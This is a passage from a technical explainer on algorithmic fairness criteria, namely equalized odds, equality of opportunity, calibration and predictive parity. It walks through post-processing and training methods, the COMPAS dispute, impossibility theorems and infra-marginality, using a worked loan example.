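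With a score, each group has an ROC curve instead of a single point. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the score's threshold moves from the strictest to the most lenient. If the score separates repayers from defaulters well, the curve rises steeply towards the upper left.

For equality of opportunity, the lender draws a horizontal line at some true positive rate and uses, for each group, the threshold at which the group's curve crosses the line. If the curves have no jumps, one threshold per group is enough and no lottery is needed. The lender needed a lottery in the example just given because 480 people shared the score of 0.9. Hardt and colleagues choose the height of the line with a ternary search, which tests two heights, discards the part of the range that cannot contain the best one, and repeats. This works because the loss has a single valley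 as a function of the true positive rate.

Baumann cites a proof that, among all rules with equal true positive rates, the best one always has a threshold for each group. But under equal positive predictive values, the best rule for a group may be an upper limit, so a lender would approve the people below a cut-off and refuse those above it.

Equalized odds is harder to satisfy, because the groups must share a point and their curves may meet only at the two ends, where the lender refuses everyone or approves everyone. The lender can instead use points below a group's curve, which it can reach with two thresholds. It approves everyone above the upper threshold, refuses everyone below the lower one, and decides at random for those in between. The highest point that all groups can reach at a given false positive rate lies on the lowest of their curves, so equalized odds limits every group to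 the accuracy of the group that is hardest to predict.

### How close the adjustment comes to the best possible rule

Hardt and colleagues prove that an adjustment that uses only the score, ignoring income, employment and everything else, wastes no information if the score is ideal. An ideal score equals the true probability of repayment given everything the lender knows, including the applicant's group.

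Any rule that uses all of an applicant's features can be replaced by one that uses only the ideal score and group. For each applicant, the lender picks a random person from the same group with the same ideal score, and applies the original rule to that person's features. The ideal score already contains everything the features reveal about repayment, so this swap changes neither the average loss nor the joint statistics of decision, group and outcome. Because equalized odds and equality of opportunity are oblivious criteria, the new rule satisfies them whenever the original rule does.

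No real score is ideal, so Hardt and colleagues also bound the loss from using an imperfect one. Let R* be the ideal score, R the actual score, Y* the best possible predictor that satisfies equalized odds, and Ŷ the best one that the lender can derive from R. For a loss ℓ that charges at most 1 per decision:

E[ℓ(Ŷ, Y)] ≤ E[ℓ(Y*, Y)] + 2√2 × d(R, R*)

The distance d compares the two scores within each combination of group and outcome, such as Group 2 repayers. It is the largest difference, at any threshold, between the share of people above the threshold on one score and the share above it on the other. If d is one percentage point, the adjusted predictor makes at most 2.8 more errors per 100 applicants than the best possible one, or about 57 more among the 2,000 applicants in the loan example. The same bound holds for equality of opportunity.

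The bound compares the adjusted predictor only with others that satisfy the same criterion and use the same information. If the lender has little useful data about one group, even the best such predictor may be poor. Hardt and colleagues therefore recommend adjusting decisions only after the decision-maker has run out of ways to collect better data.

### The study of American credit scores

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 301,536 credit scores from 2003, which the credit bureau TransUnion produced and the Federal Reserve published in summary form. The scores run from 300 to 850. A person counted as having defaulted if they fell 90 days behind on any account during a follow-up period of 18 to 24 months. They compared Asian, Black, Hispanic and white non-Hispanic people.

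Lenders often require a score of 620 for their best rates, and that score corresponded to a default rate of 18%. The study assumed that a lender breaks even at that default rate, so approving someone who defaults costs 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as refusing someone who would repay. It then calculated the most profitable version of each of five rules.

| Rule | How it sets thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
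|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | For each group, the score at which 82% do not default | 100% |
| Race-blind | One score for everyone, at which 82% do not default overall | 99.3% |
| Equality of opportunity | One score per group, so that the same share of non-defaulters qualify | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Two scores per group with a lottery in between, so that the same shares of non-defaulters and of defaulters qualify | 80.2% |
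| Demographic parity | One score per group, so that the same share of each group qualify | 69.8% |

Under the maximum-profit and race-blind rules, Black people who would not default had a much harder time qualifying for loans than other non-defaulters. Under demographic parity, they had an easier time than the others. The thresholds for equality of opportunity fell between those for maximum profit and demographic parity. Equality of opportunity reduced the lender's profit by 7.2%, compared with 30.2% for demographic parity.

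Equalized odds cost the lender much more than equality of opportunity because the scores predicted default most accurately for white borrowers. A lender can still use that accuracy if it only has to equalize true positive rates, but not if it has to satisfy equalized odds. The scores were less accurate for Asian borrowers than for white borrowers, even though Asian borrowers' credit was no worse. A group's ROC curve is lower when the score separates its repayers from its defaulters less well, whatever the group's default rate.

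Equality of opportunity is a weaker criterion than equalized odds, so it can never cost more, but where demographic parity ranks depends on these data and this break-even point. The percentages are illustrative, and a bank could not use the table to estimate its own losses. The study counted a default on any of a person's accounts because the higher rate brought out the difference between the two criteria. At the same cut-off, the chance of default on an individual new loan was only about 2%.

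### Putting the constraint into training

The adjustment requires the lender to know each applicant's group when it decides, and to treat the same score differently depending on the group, which the law may forbid. Building the constraint into training avoids both requirements. The developer needs to know people's groups in the training data, but the finished predictor can work without group information.

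*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a widely used method for training a predictor with the criterion as a constraint. The method converts the constrained problem into a series of ordinary training problems in which some errors are weighted more heavily than others, so a developer can keep using existing training software. It works like a game in which one player sets penalties, raising them wherever the predictors trained so far violate the constraint, and the other trains a new predictor that minimizes errors plus penalties. The rounds continue until neither player could gain much by changing strategy.

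In the loan example, the lender approves 660 of 900 repayers (73%) across both groups, but only 60% of those in Group 2. Suppose the first player responds with a penalty of 0.05 on that shortfall. By the formula of Agarwal and colleagues, wrongly refusing a Group 2 repayer then counts as 1.22 errors, and wrongly refusing a Group 1 repayer counts as 0.89. The total weight on repayers stays the same, but training the next predictor puts more emphasis on identifying repayers in Group 2. If a gap remains, the penalty rises. Unlike a lottery among refused applicants, this can lead the predictor to use features that distinguish Group 2's repayers from its defaulters.

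The final predictor is a random mixture of the predictors from all the rounds. For each applicant, the lender draws one of them at random and follows its prediction. As in the adjustment method, randomness allows better combinations of accuracy and fairness. Agarwal and colleagues also offer a simpler search that yields a single predictor without randomness, but it is feasible only with very few groups.

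The method covers demographic parity, equalized odds and equality of opportunity, but not predictive parity or calibration, because each constraint must be an average over a fixed set of people. The set of approved applicants changes when the predictor changes, but the set of repayers stays the same.

Agarwal and colleagues compared their method with the 2016 adjustment on four datasets, covering income, rearrest, bar exam results and occupations. The adjustment reduced the gaps until they were statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it sometimes made more errors than the new method at a similar gap. The new method also let them choose any compromise between errors and fairness. Most of the approaches they tested removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, although two older methods that alter the training data did worse. One of them, which gives some training examples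 more weight than others, often left substantial gaps.

### When adjusting afterwards fails

Adjustment is limited by the information the trained predictor provides. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) constructs a case in which the predictor provides no useful information. Srebro, one of the three proposers of the original method, co-wrote the paper.

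Suppose half of all applicants would repay, and the lender knows each applicant's group and payment record. Group 1 contains 95% of repayers, and Group 2 contains 95% of defaulters. The payment record matches the outcome 90% of the time in both groups. The most accurate yes-or-no predictor approves everyone in Group 1 and refuses everyone in Group 2, which is right 95% of the time. It ignores the payment record because group membership is stronger evidence. Its true positive rate is 100% in Group 1 and 0% in Group 2.

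A lender adjusting this predictor knows only each applicant's group, so it can equalize the rates only by approving the same share of each group at random, which is right half the time. Approving everyone with a good payment record would also satisfy equalized odds, and would be right 90% of the time.

This case is consistent with the near-optimality theorem, which concerns scores close to the true probabilities. In Group 1, the ideal score would be about 99% for applicants with good records and 68% for those with bad records. In Group 2, it would be about 32% and 1%. With thresholds of 80% for Group 1 and 20% for Group 2, a lender would approve exactly the applicants with good records. The information needed to do this is lost when training reduces the score to a yes or a no. Woodworth and colleagues show that it can also be missing from a score if the developer allows only very simple models,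 which may use group membership and drop the payment record. A developer who plans to adjust decisions later should therefore keep the scores and avoid restricting the model too tightly.

Woodworth and colleagues propose combining both approaches, and prove that their procedure makes nearly the best possible use of limited data. The developer splits the data in two, trains a predictor on one half under an approximate constraint, and uses the other half to adjust the decisions. Training under a constraint keeps useful features in the predictor. The adjustment removes the gap that tends to reappear on new people, which can be larger for more flexible models.

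They also prove that finding a good predictor under the constraint can take exponential time in the worst case, even for simple linear models. Agarwal and colleagues set this difficulty aside by assuming that the developer has an algorithm that solves the weighted training problems. Practical algorithms solve these problems only approximately, but usually well enough to be useful.

### How the methods compare in practice

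By 2023, hundreds of papers had proposed improvements on the 2016 adjustment. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested whether these methods were actually better. Hardt had co-invented the 2016 adjustment, but the experiment was large and its code is public. They trained 11,000 models on six datasets, mostly American census data, to predict outcomes such as income or health insurance coverage. They tested twenty combinations of model and method, and the methods included the one by Agarwal and colleagues.

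Cruz and Hardt identified two flaws in earlier comparisons. One was that researchers usually applied the adjustment until the error rates were exactly equal, while the competing methods left small gaps, which add fewer errors. In the loan example, a lender that tolerated a gap of five percentage points in each error rate would avoid about 40 of the 119 additional errors that exact equalized odds requires. Cruz and Hardt wrote a linear program that finds the best adjustment for any permitted gap. In one of their examples, a gap of five points also made the lottery unnecessary.

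The other flaw was that competing methods often started from different underlying models, so a method could appear fairer at a given accuracy only because its model predicted better. Cruz and Hardt dealt with this through what they call unprocessing. They took each model trained to be fair and chose new group thresholds purely for accuracy, which showed how accurate its scores would have been without the fairness constraint. They then picked the model with the most accurate scores, regardless of fairness, and adjusted it to every level of the gap.

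This adjusted model matched or beat all the others at every level on every dataset, within statistical error. Methods that changed the training data did worst, and methods that constrained the model during training did better. Agarwal and colleagues' method took about ten times as long to train as the same type of model without a constraint.

The other methods can still be useful despite this result. In three of the five census tasks, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method, possibly because those methods use more computing power. Cruz and Hardt also tested only tabular data, where standard models probably come close to the ideal score. On images or text, the conditions of the theorem may not hold, and a failure like the one Woodworth and colleagues constructed is more plausible.

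The ranking also depends on what a comparison measures. *ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark of fairness methods, found that the adjustment software of Cruz and Hardt performed very well on final yes-or-no decisions. On scores, both that software and the method of Agarwal and colleagues did much worse, because neither is designed to produce good scores. An institution that passes a score to a human decision-maker would have reason to prefer a method designed for scores. *ABCFair* also found that fewer methods could equalize true positive rates than could equalize approval rates.

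Later work has mostly supported adjustment and extended it. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) introduces a version that limits several gaps between groups at once, including gaps in approval rates, true positive rates and positive predictive values. On rearrest and income data, this version kept each gap to about five percentage points, with a slightly looser limit where it could not meet all the limits together.

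*Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) compares the approaches on synthetic data with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit what can be learned about any one person. The noise can widen gaps between groups. Across four datasets, adjusting decisions after training gave the most stable combination of fairness and accuracy. Constraints during training preserved accuracy but reduced the gaps less. Reweighting the training data reliably reduced the gaps but often lowered accuracy.

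*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) reports less favourable results from applying the adjustment tool in Fairlearn, a popular open-source toolkit, to data from eight settings. With the tool set to equalized odds, the gap in error rates narrowed for 15 of 21 models and widened for six. For one model that predicted bar exam results, the gap fell from 53 percentage points to less than one. Three of the six models whose gap widened used lending data where the gap had started below eight points, so there was little to correct.

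The other three failures involved random forests, which can almost memorize their training data. Narla had set the thresholds on the same records used to train the models, as the toolkit's examples do. A random forest looks nearly perfect on those records, so thresholds that equalize its rates there may not equalize them for new people. In the original test for demographic parity on student grades, the random forest's gap had risen to 36 points. When Narla repeated the test with thresholds set on separate records, the gap fell from 24 points to less than one. Woodworth and colleagues' two-step procedure avoids this mistake by keeping separate data for the adjustment. Very small groups distorted other results, because a few people could determine the size of a gap.

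Narla's lending results also show how much the choice of loss matters. With the tool set to demographic parity, one model's predictions of default became almost equally common across income levels. But the tool achieved this by raising the share of borrowers it labelled as defaulters from under 4% to about 40% at every income level, although only 20% of borrowers defaulted. Checking only the gap between income levels would not reveal this increase. The tool was maximizing balanced accuracy, which gives defaulters as a class the same weight as repayers, while the original model had used an ordinary threshold of one half. Part of the increase therefore came from the new objective and not from the fairness constraint.

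### Adjusting without knowing the group

Some developers have tried to keep the convenience of adjusting predictions after training without using an applicant's group. *CAFP* (Arévalo and Oliva, 2026) averages two of the trained model's predictions for each person, one for each value of the protected attribute. A lender using this method would not need to know the applicant's actual value.

In nine tests on income, rearrest and credit data, the method reduced the average gap in error rates by up to 45% but did not equalize the rates. Accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the original model's. Averaging removes the direct effect of the protected attribute but leaves the effect of every other feature that differs between groups. Averaging also changes nothing if the original model never received the attribute as an input. A lender that cannot lawfully give race to its model would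 have to build the constraint into training, and would still need to know or estimate the race of the people in its training data.

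## Conflicts with equal approval rates, predictive parity and calibration

When base rates differ between groups, a predictor that satisfies equalized odds almost always fails equal approval rates, predictive parity and calibration, however it is built. Equality of opportunity is a weaker criterion, so it is compatible with these three in more cases. Researchers worked out these results in 2016 and 2017, during a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending.

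### The COMPAS dispute

Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), in *Machine Bias*, reported for ProPublica that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. They had obtained scores for over 7,000 people whom police in Broward County, Florida, arrested during 2013 and 2014, and looked at who faced new charges in the two years that followed. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10. Its developer, the company Northpointe, labels scores up to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. Their published counts give these rates:

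| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (reoffended within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| Share labelled medium or high risk | 59% | 35% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

The reporters focused on error rates. Besides the gap in false positives, they stressed that COMPAS labelled 48% of white reoffenders as low risk, compared with 28% of Black reoffenders.

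Northpointe disputed the analysis and pointed to the last row of the table. Black and white defendants whom COMPAS labelled as higher risk were about equally likely to reoffend, so the tool satisfied predictive parity. Another group of critics showed that its scores were calibrated.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed the data on these 6,150 defendants and found that both sides' factual claims were correct. COMPAS was approximately calibrated and satisfied predictive parity at the cut-off ProPublica used and at every higher one, but its error rates differed between the groups at every cut-off. The gap was still large at the higher cut-off that some of ProPublica's critics preferred. When ProPublica counted only high scores as predictions of reoffending, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely rated high risk.

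*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies an error in how ProPublica built its dataset, which neither side noticed at the time. The error raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the predictive values but has little effect on the error rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. Arrest records are also an imperfect measure of who commits crimes, which affects every figure in the table.

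In both the table and the loan example, the group with the higher base rate has the higher true positive rate and the higher false positive rate. Chouldechova and, independently, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, showed that this is no coincidence.

### Equal approval rates

The simplest conflict is between equalized odds and demographic parity. A lender's approvals consist of people who would repay and people who would default. If a share p of a group would repay, and TPR and FPR are the group's true and false positive rates, then

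approval rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR = FPR + p × (TPR − FPR)

In the loan example, this gives 20% + 0.6 × 60% = 56% for Group 1 and 10% + 0.3 × 50% = 25% for Group 2, which are the approval rates in the original table.

Under equalized odds, TPR and FPR are the same in both groups. Subtracting one group's approval rate from the other's then leaves

gap in approval rates = (TPR − FPR) × gap in base rates

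The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. In the second case, the lender approves defaulters at the same rate as repayers, so its decisions are no better than random.

In *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, McNamara (2019) concludes from this formula that equalized odds makes the gap in approval rates smaller than the gap in base rates if the predictor is better than chance but imperfect, because TPR − FPR then lies between 0 and 1. When the lender in the loan example adjusted its decisions to satisfy equalized odds, both groups had a TPR of 62.5% and an FPR of 15.6%. The gap in approval rates fell from 31 percentage points to 14, which is 47% of the 30-point gap in base rates. Someone who objects to any narrowing of the difference in outcomes can therefore have equalized odds only with a perfect predictor.

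In *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) prove the same conflict geometrically. For a fixed approval rate, the possible pairs of FPR and TPR for a group form a straight line, whose slope depends on the base rate. If two groups have the same approval rate but different base rates, their lines cross at a single point, where TPR, FPR and the approval rate are all equal. In their example, a bank preselects mortgage applications from experienced and young workers. A third of the experienced workers and a tenth of the young ones would repay on time. Preselecting a random 30% of each group satisfies both statistical parity and equalized odds. A more useful predictor, with a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 30% in both groups, selects 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young ones.

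Kleinberg and colleagues had already noted this conflict in 2016. Bargh and colleagues add a warning for people who check only approval rates because they don't know the true outcomes. Approval rates can be equal when error rates are not, and vice versa. They advise finding out whether base rates differ before relying on demographic parity. This advice is sensible but hard to apply, because an auditor who doesn't know the outcomes can only estimate the base rates.

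Equality of opportunity, by contrast, is compatible with demographic parity because it allows false positive rates to differ, but satisfying both with a mediocre predictor is expensive for the lender. In the loan example, if the lender randomly withdrew 7% of Group 1's approvals and reversed 36% of Group 2's refusals, it would approve 52% of each group and 74% of the repayers in each. But the false positive rate would be 19% in Group 1 and 43% in Group 2, and the lender would approve 298 defaulters in Group 2 instead of 70.

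### Predictive parity

Chouldechova links the error rates to the positive predictive value (PPV) with an identity that holds for any yes-or-no predictor. In a group of N applicants, the lender approves N × p × TPR repayers and N × (1 − p) × FPR defaulters. Among the people it approves, the ratio of defaulters to repayers is (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal and rearranging gives

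FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For Group 1, p/(1 − p) is 1.5, and the lender approves one defaulter for every six repayers, so the FPR is 1.5 × 1/6 × 80% = 20%.

If two groups have the same TPR, FPR and PPV, they must also have the same p/(1 − p), and therefore the same base rate p. The only useful exception is a predictor with no false positives. A lender that approved half of the repayers in each group and no defaulters would satisfy equalized odds and predictive parity whatever the base rates, because everyone it approved would repay.

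In the adjusted loan example, both groups have a TPR of 62.5% and an FPR of 15.6%, so the lender is four times as likely to approve a repayer as a defaulter. But Group 1 has three repayers for every two defaulters, while Group 2 has three for every seven. Among approved applicants, the ratio of repayers to defaulters is therefore 6 to 1 in Group 1 and 12 to 7 in Group 2, which gives positive predictive values of 86% and 63%. Before the adjustment they were 86% and 72%, so equalizing the error rates widened the gap.

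By the identity, if COMPAS had had the same predictive value and true positive rate for both groups, the difference in base rates alone would have made the false positive rate for Black defendants 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The ratio ProPublica found was 1.9. It was higher because COMPAS identified 72% of Black reoffenders and only 52% of white ones, though its slightly higher predictive value for Black defendants partly offset this.

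Chouldechova calls the gaps in error rates a direct consequence of predictive parity and unequal base rates, but the identity implies only that at least one error rate must differ, not which one or by how much. A stricter cut-off for Black defendants could have equalized the false positive rates, which is what equality of opportunity requires when the positive target is reoffending. It would also have raised the predictive value for Black defendants, which was already higher, and so moved the tool further from predictive parity.

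Equality of opportunity and predictive parity can nevertheless hold together, because the identity still allows the false positive rates to differ. For Group 2 to match Group 1's true positive rate of 80% and predictive value of 86%, its false positive rate would have to be

3/7 × 1/6 × 80% = 5.7%

The lender would approve 240 repayers and 40 defaulters in Group 2, compared with 180 and 70 now. To approve more repayers and fewer defaulters, the lender would need a better predictor, because adjusting the existing decisions cannot do both.

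With the calibrated scores introduced earlier, the lender could satisfy both criteria by approving 300 applicants instead of 810. In Group 2, 100 applicants score 0.9, and 90 of them would repay. If the lender approved only these 100 and a random 200 of the 480 who score 0.9 in Group 1, the true positive rate would be 30% and the predictive value 90% in both groups.

### Calibration

Many institutions give a score to a human decision-maker, so Kleinberg and colleagues asked whether scores could avoid the conflict. They consider calibration essential because without it, a judge would have an incentive to treat people with the same score differently according to their group. For example, a score of 0.6 might mean a 70% chance of reoffending in one group and a 50% chance in another.

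They consider two balance conditions alongside calibration within groups. The average score of people whose target is positive should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of people whose target is negative. The two balance conditions are a version of equalized odds for scores, but they compare only averages, not whole distributions.

The proof is short. Among people with a calibrated score of s, a share s turn out positive, so their scores add up to the number of positives. For example, ten applicants who score 0.6 have a total score of 6, and six of them repay. A whole group's total score therefore equals its number of positives, so its average score equals its base rate, p.

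Now let x be the average score of the positives and y the average score of the negatives. If the balance conditions hold, x and y are the same in both groups. A group's average score is also px + (1 − p)y, so in each group

px + (1 − p)y = p

Subtracting Group 2's equation from Group 1's gives

(p₁ − p₂)(x − y) = p₁ − p₂

If the base rates differ, then x − y = 1. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, x must be 1 and y must be 0, so the predictor is perfect. If the base rates are equal, the lender can satisfy all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as their score, but this doesn't help the lender choose between applicants.

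The proof does not depend on how the scores were produced, so it also applies to probabilities that a human expert assigns. Its first step also shows that calibrated scores cannot have equal averages across groups with different base rates, because calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate.

Suppose the refused applicants in the loan example also have calibrated scores, 0.27 for everyone refused in Group 1 and 0.16 in Group 2. The average score of repayers is then 0.75 in Group 1 and 0.51 in Group 2, and the average score of defaulters is 0.37 in Group 1 and 0.21 in Group 2. Repayers in Group 2 look less creditworthy on average than repayers in Group 1, even though the scores are calibrated in both groups.

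*The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) shows that, under very general conditions, a model with low prediction error is often calibrated within groups without any special effort. A developer who only makes a score accurate will therefore tend to satisfy calibration, and will violate the balance conditions if base rates differ.

The theorem restricts only the scores, so a lender's decisions can satisfy equalized odds while the scores remain calibrated. This happened when the lender lowered Group 1's true positive rate by refusing the lowest-scoring applicants it had approved from that group. But the groups then have different cut-offs, and an applicant with a score of 0.6 gets a loan in Group 2 but not in Group 1. Predictive parity also fails, because the groups' positive predictive values are 90% and 72%.

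### Calibration with one equal error rate

*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows when a calibrated score can also satisfy one of the balance conditions, and what the developer must give up to achieve this. The developer can equalize across groups the average score of positives, the average score of negatives, or one weighted combination of the two kinds of error. Equalizing two of these at once again requires equal base rates or a perfect predictor.

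Their method makes the score less informative for the group with the smaller error by replacing the scores of a random share of its members with the group's base rate. The scores remain calibrated because randomly chosen members turn out positive at the base rate. The replacement lowers the average score of the group's positives towards the base rate, and the developer picks the share that makes this average equal in the two groups.

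This method fails in the loan example, where repayers' scores average 0.75 in Group 1 and 0.51 in Group 2. Even if the lender replaced every score in Group 1 with that group's base rate of 0.6, the average for its repayers would fall only to 0.6, which is still above 0.51.

If better data raised the average score of Group 2's repayers to 0.675, the lender could equalize the repayers' averages by discarding the scores of a random half of Group 1. This would not improve any score in Group 2. It would raise the average for Group 1's defaulters from 0.37 to 0.49 while the average for Group 2's stayed at 0.14, widening the gap from 23 points to 35.

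Pleiss and colleagues find their own method unsatisfactory, since it makes predictions worse for one group and decides by lot whose information to ignore. They nevertheless prove that, if the developer can't improve the original predictors, no other calibrated solution makes fewer errors. They tested it on three datasets:

- **Income.** The method equalized false negatives between women and men, but it increased the difference in false positives.
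- **Heart disease.** They gave a missed diagnosis three times the weight of a false alarm. Middle-aged and older patients already had almost the same total cost, so the method changed little.
- **COMPAS.** Equalizing false positives was impossible. Even giving every white defendant the base rate for white defendants would not have raised their false positives to the level for Black defendants.

They conclude that it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to combine them partially, and that improving the predictor for the worse-served group would help more than either. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) develops this idea by replacing random withholding with decisions about how much information to gather. For the same total amount of information, this gives both groups substantially fewer false positives and false negatives than randomization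 does, while keeping the scores calibrated and one error rate equal. The method works only where there is useful information to collect.

### Allowing small gaps

Bell, Bynum and colleagues object in *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) that the impossibility results concern exact equality, which practitioners rarely require. An institution might accept false positive rates that differ by two, five or even ten percentage points.

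Kleinberg and colleagues had anticipated this objection with an approximate version of their theorem. As the permitted gaps shrink towards zero, either the base rates must become nearly equal or the predictor nearly perfect. But how nearly depends on the size of the gaps, and the subtraction in the proof above gives a simple bound. If the scores are calibrated, and the average scores of positives and of negatives may each differ between groups by up to e, then in each group

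x − y ≥ 1 − e/(p₁ − p₂)

where Group 1 has the higher base rate. With base rates 10 points apart and a tolerance of 5 points, positives must score at least 0.5 higher than negatives on average. With the loan example's 30-point difference, the minimum is 0.83, and the actual figures are 0.38 for Group 1 and 0.31 for Group 2. A tolerance as large as the difference in base rates removes the restriction altogether, while a much smaller one hardly helps.

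Bell and colleagues used Chouldechova's identity to study yes-or-no decisions. They rounded all rates to whole percentages and counted the combinations that kept the gaps in false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values within a chosen limit. Across all pairs of base rates, the count rose from 3,640 with no gap allowed to 199,314 with gaps of up to ten points. With a five-point limit, they found many combinations when base rates differed by less than 20 points. Base rates near 50% and high predictive values also allowed more combinations.

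They then looked for such combinations in five real datasets. For each prediction task, they asked whether anyone could select a given share of the people while keeping all three gaps within the limits, even if 30% of those selected were false positives.

| Prediction | Base rates | Shares that could be selected fairly |
|---|---|---|
| Loan default in Taiwan | Women 21%, men 24% | All |
| Mathematics exam in Ukraine | Rural students 40%, urban students 28% | 5% to 90% |
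| Diabetes in Bangladesh | Women 90%, men 45% | 5% to 10% |
| German exam in Ukraine | Rural students 27%, urban students 9% | None |

These selections used the true outcomes, which a real predictor has to estimate. The experiments therefore show that fair selections exist, but not that a developer could train a model to find them from the available features.

The results also depend on measuring gaps in percentage points. When the lender in the loan example approved only 300 people, the two groups had equal true positive rates and predictive values, and their false positive rates were 5% and 1.4%. Bell and colleagues would count this as fair at a five-point tolerance. But a defaulter in Group 1 was still 3.5 times as likely to get a loan as one in Group 2. By the identity, this ratio stays the same however many people the lender approves, as long as true positive rates and predictive values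 are equal across the groups. The gap in percentage points is small because the lender approves few people, and it refuses 70% of the repayers in each group.

### Weaker versions of calibration

Some philosophers have looked for a weaker form of calibration that is compatible with exact equalized odds. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart 2024) reviews several failed attempts. One, called base rate tracking, requires only that the difference between average score and base rate be the same for every group, so a predictor could overestimate everyone's chances by the same amount. But a group's average score is px + (1 − p)y, where p is its base rate and x and y are the average scores of its positives and negatives. Equalized odds makes x and y the same for every group, so when base rates differ, base rate tracking requires x − y = 1, which again only a perfect predictor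 satisfies.

Their own proposal, spanning, requires a group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores its members receive. If a quarter of a group would reoffend, a tool that gave every member a score above 0.25 would violate spanning, because it would overestimate the risk of the group as a whole. They give examples that satisfy both spanning and equalized odds. In one, Group 1 has one positive among three people, Group 2 has two among three, and in both groups every positive receives a score of 2/3 and every negative a score of 1/3.

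But spanning preserves little of what makes calibration useful. A yes-or-no predictor satisfies it whenever it approves at least one person and refuses at least one in each group, since its scores are then 0 and 1. The adjusted loan example therefore satisfies both spanning and equalized odds, even though 86% of approved applicants repay in one group and 63% in the other. Nielsen and Stewart accept that spanning is weak and propose it as a necessary but not sufficient condition for fairness. They also argue that developers who must meet equalized odds can't satisfy spanning by assigning a few arbitrary scores of 0 and 1, because they would need to know the outcomes to equalize the error rates that way. But a lender that approved a random half of each group would satisfy both conditions on average without knowing anything about its applicants.

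Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions. Beigang's 2023 paper on reconciling the criteria described the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues as a conflict between two other conditions. One requires people with the same outcome to have the same distribution of scores in every group, and the other requires people with the same score to turn out positive at the same rate in every group. Nielsen and Stewart point out that these conditions can both hold when base rates differ. In their example, every positive scores 0.8 and every negative scores 0.75, so the scores are not calibrated, but each score corresponds to the same rate of positives in both groups. This exception is limited, because such scores separate positives from negatives completely, and relabelling them 1 and 0 would produce a perfect predictor.

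## Whether unequal error rates show unfairness

When base rates differ, a lender that wants equal error rates usually has to give up calibrated scores or apply different thresholds to different groups. Some critics think neither is worth doing, because unequal error rates do not show that a predictor is unfair. Their two strongest arguments are a statistical argument about people far from the threshold and a thought experiment about coins.

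How much these arguments prove depends on what people claim about unequal error rates. Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, separates claims that the debate often runs together:

- **Definition.** Unequal error rates are unfair in themselves, so a fair predictor never has them.
- **Evidence.** Unequal error rates are a reason to suspect unfairness, which further facts may confirm or remove.
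- **Constraint.** Forcing the error rates to be equal makes a predictor fairer.

Fleisher explains the evidence claim by comparing unequal error rates to fingerprints on a murder weapon. Fingerprints count against a suspect, even though a murderer can wear gloves or use a weapon stolen from an innocent person. Wiping the weapon clean would change the evidence but not who committed the murder. ProPublica's case against COMPAS needs something like the definition claim if the gap in error rates alone is to prove bias. Developers who train a predictor to have equal error rates rely on the constraint claim.

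### Infra-marginality

In the loan example with calibrated scores, the lender applies one standard to everyone. It approves applicants with at least a 50% chance of repaying and refuses the rest.

| Chance of repaying | Decision | Group 1 applicants | Of whom repay | Group 2 applicants | Of whom repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Approve | 480 | 432 | 100 | 90 |
| 60% | Approve | 80 | 48 | 150 | 90 |
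| 27% | Refuse | 440 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| 16% | Refuse | 0 | 0 | 750 | 120 |

The lender always makes the same decision for two applicants with the same chance of repaying, yet the true positive rate is 80% in Group 1 and 60% in Group 2. The rates differ because most of Group 1's repayers look very safe to the lender, while 40% of Group 2's repayers are among the 750 applicants who look like poor risks.

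Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this the problem of infra-marginality. The margin is the lender's approval threshold, which here is a 60% chance of repaying for both groups. A group's true positive rate depends on how strict that threshold is, but also on how many of the group's members are so far from it that the lender would treat them the same way under almost any sensible threshold.

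A group can even have the higher true positive rate while facing the stricter standard. Suppose the lender started refusing Group 1 applicants with a 60% chance of repaying while still approving Group 2 applicants with the same chance. Group 1's true positive rate would be 72%, still above Group 2's 60%.

Error rates can also change without any change in how defendants are treated. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine that prosecutors begin to pursue minor drug offences that mostly involve Black people. Suppose a court used to detain 300 of 1,000 Black defendants who would not reoffend, a false positive rate of 30%. If police now arrest 500 more Black people who would not reoffend and the court releases them all, the rate falls to 20%, even though the policy has harmed the Black community.

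The infra-marginality objection applies to every rate calculated from a confusion matrix. In the table, the positive predictive values are 86% and 72%, again with a single threshold. The objection is therefore as much a problem for predictive parity, which COMPAS's developer cited in its defence, as for the error rates ProPublica cited against it.

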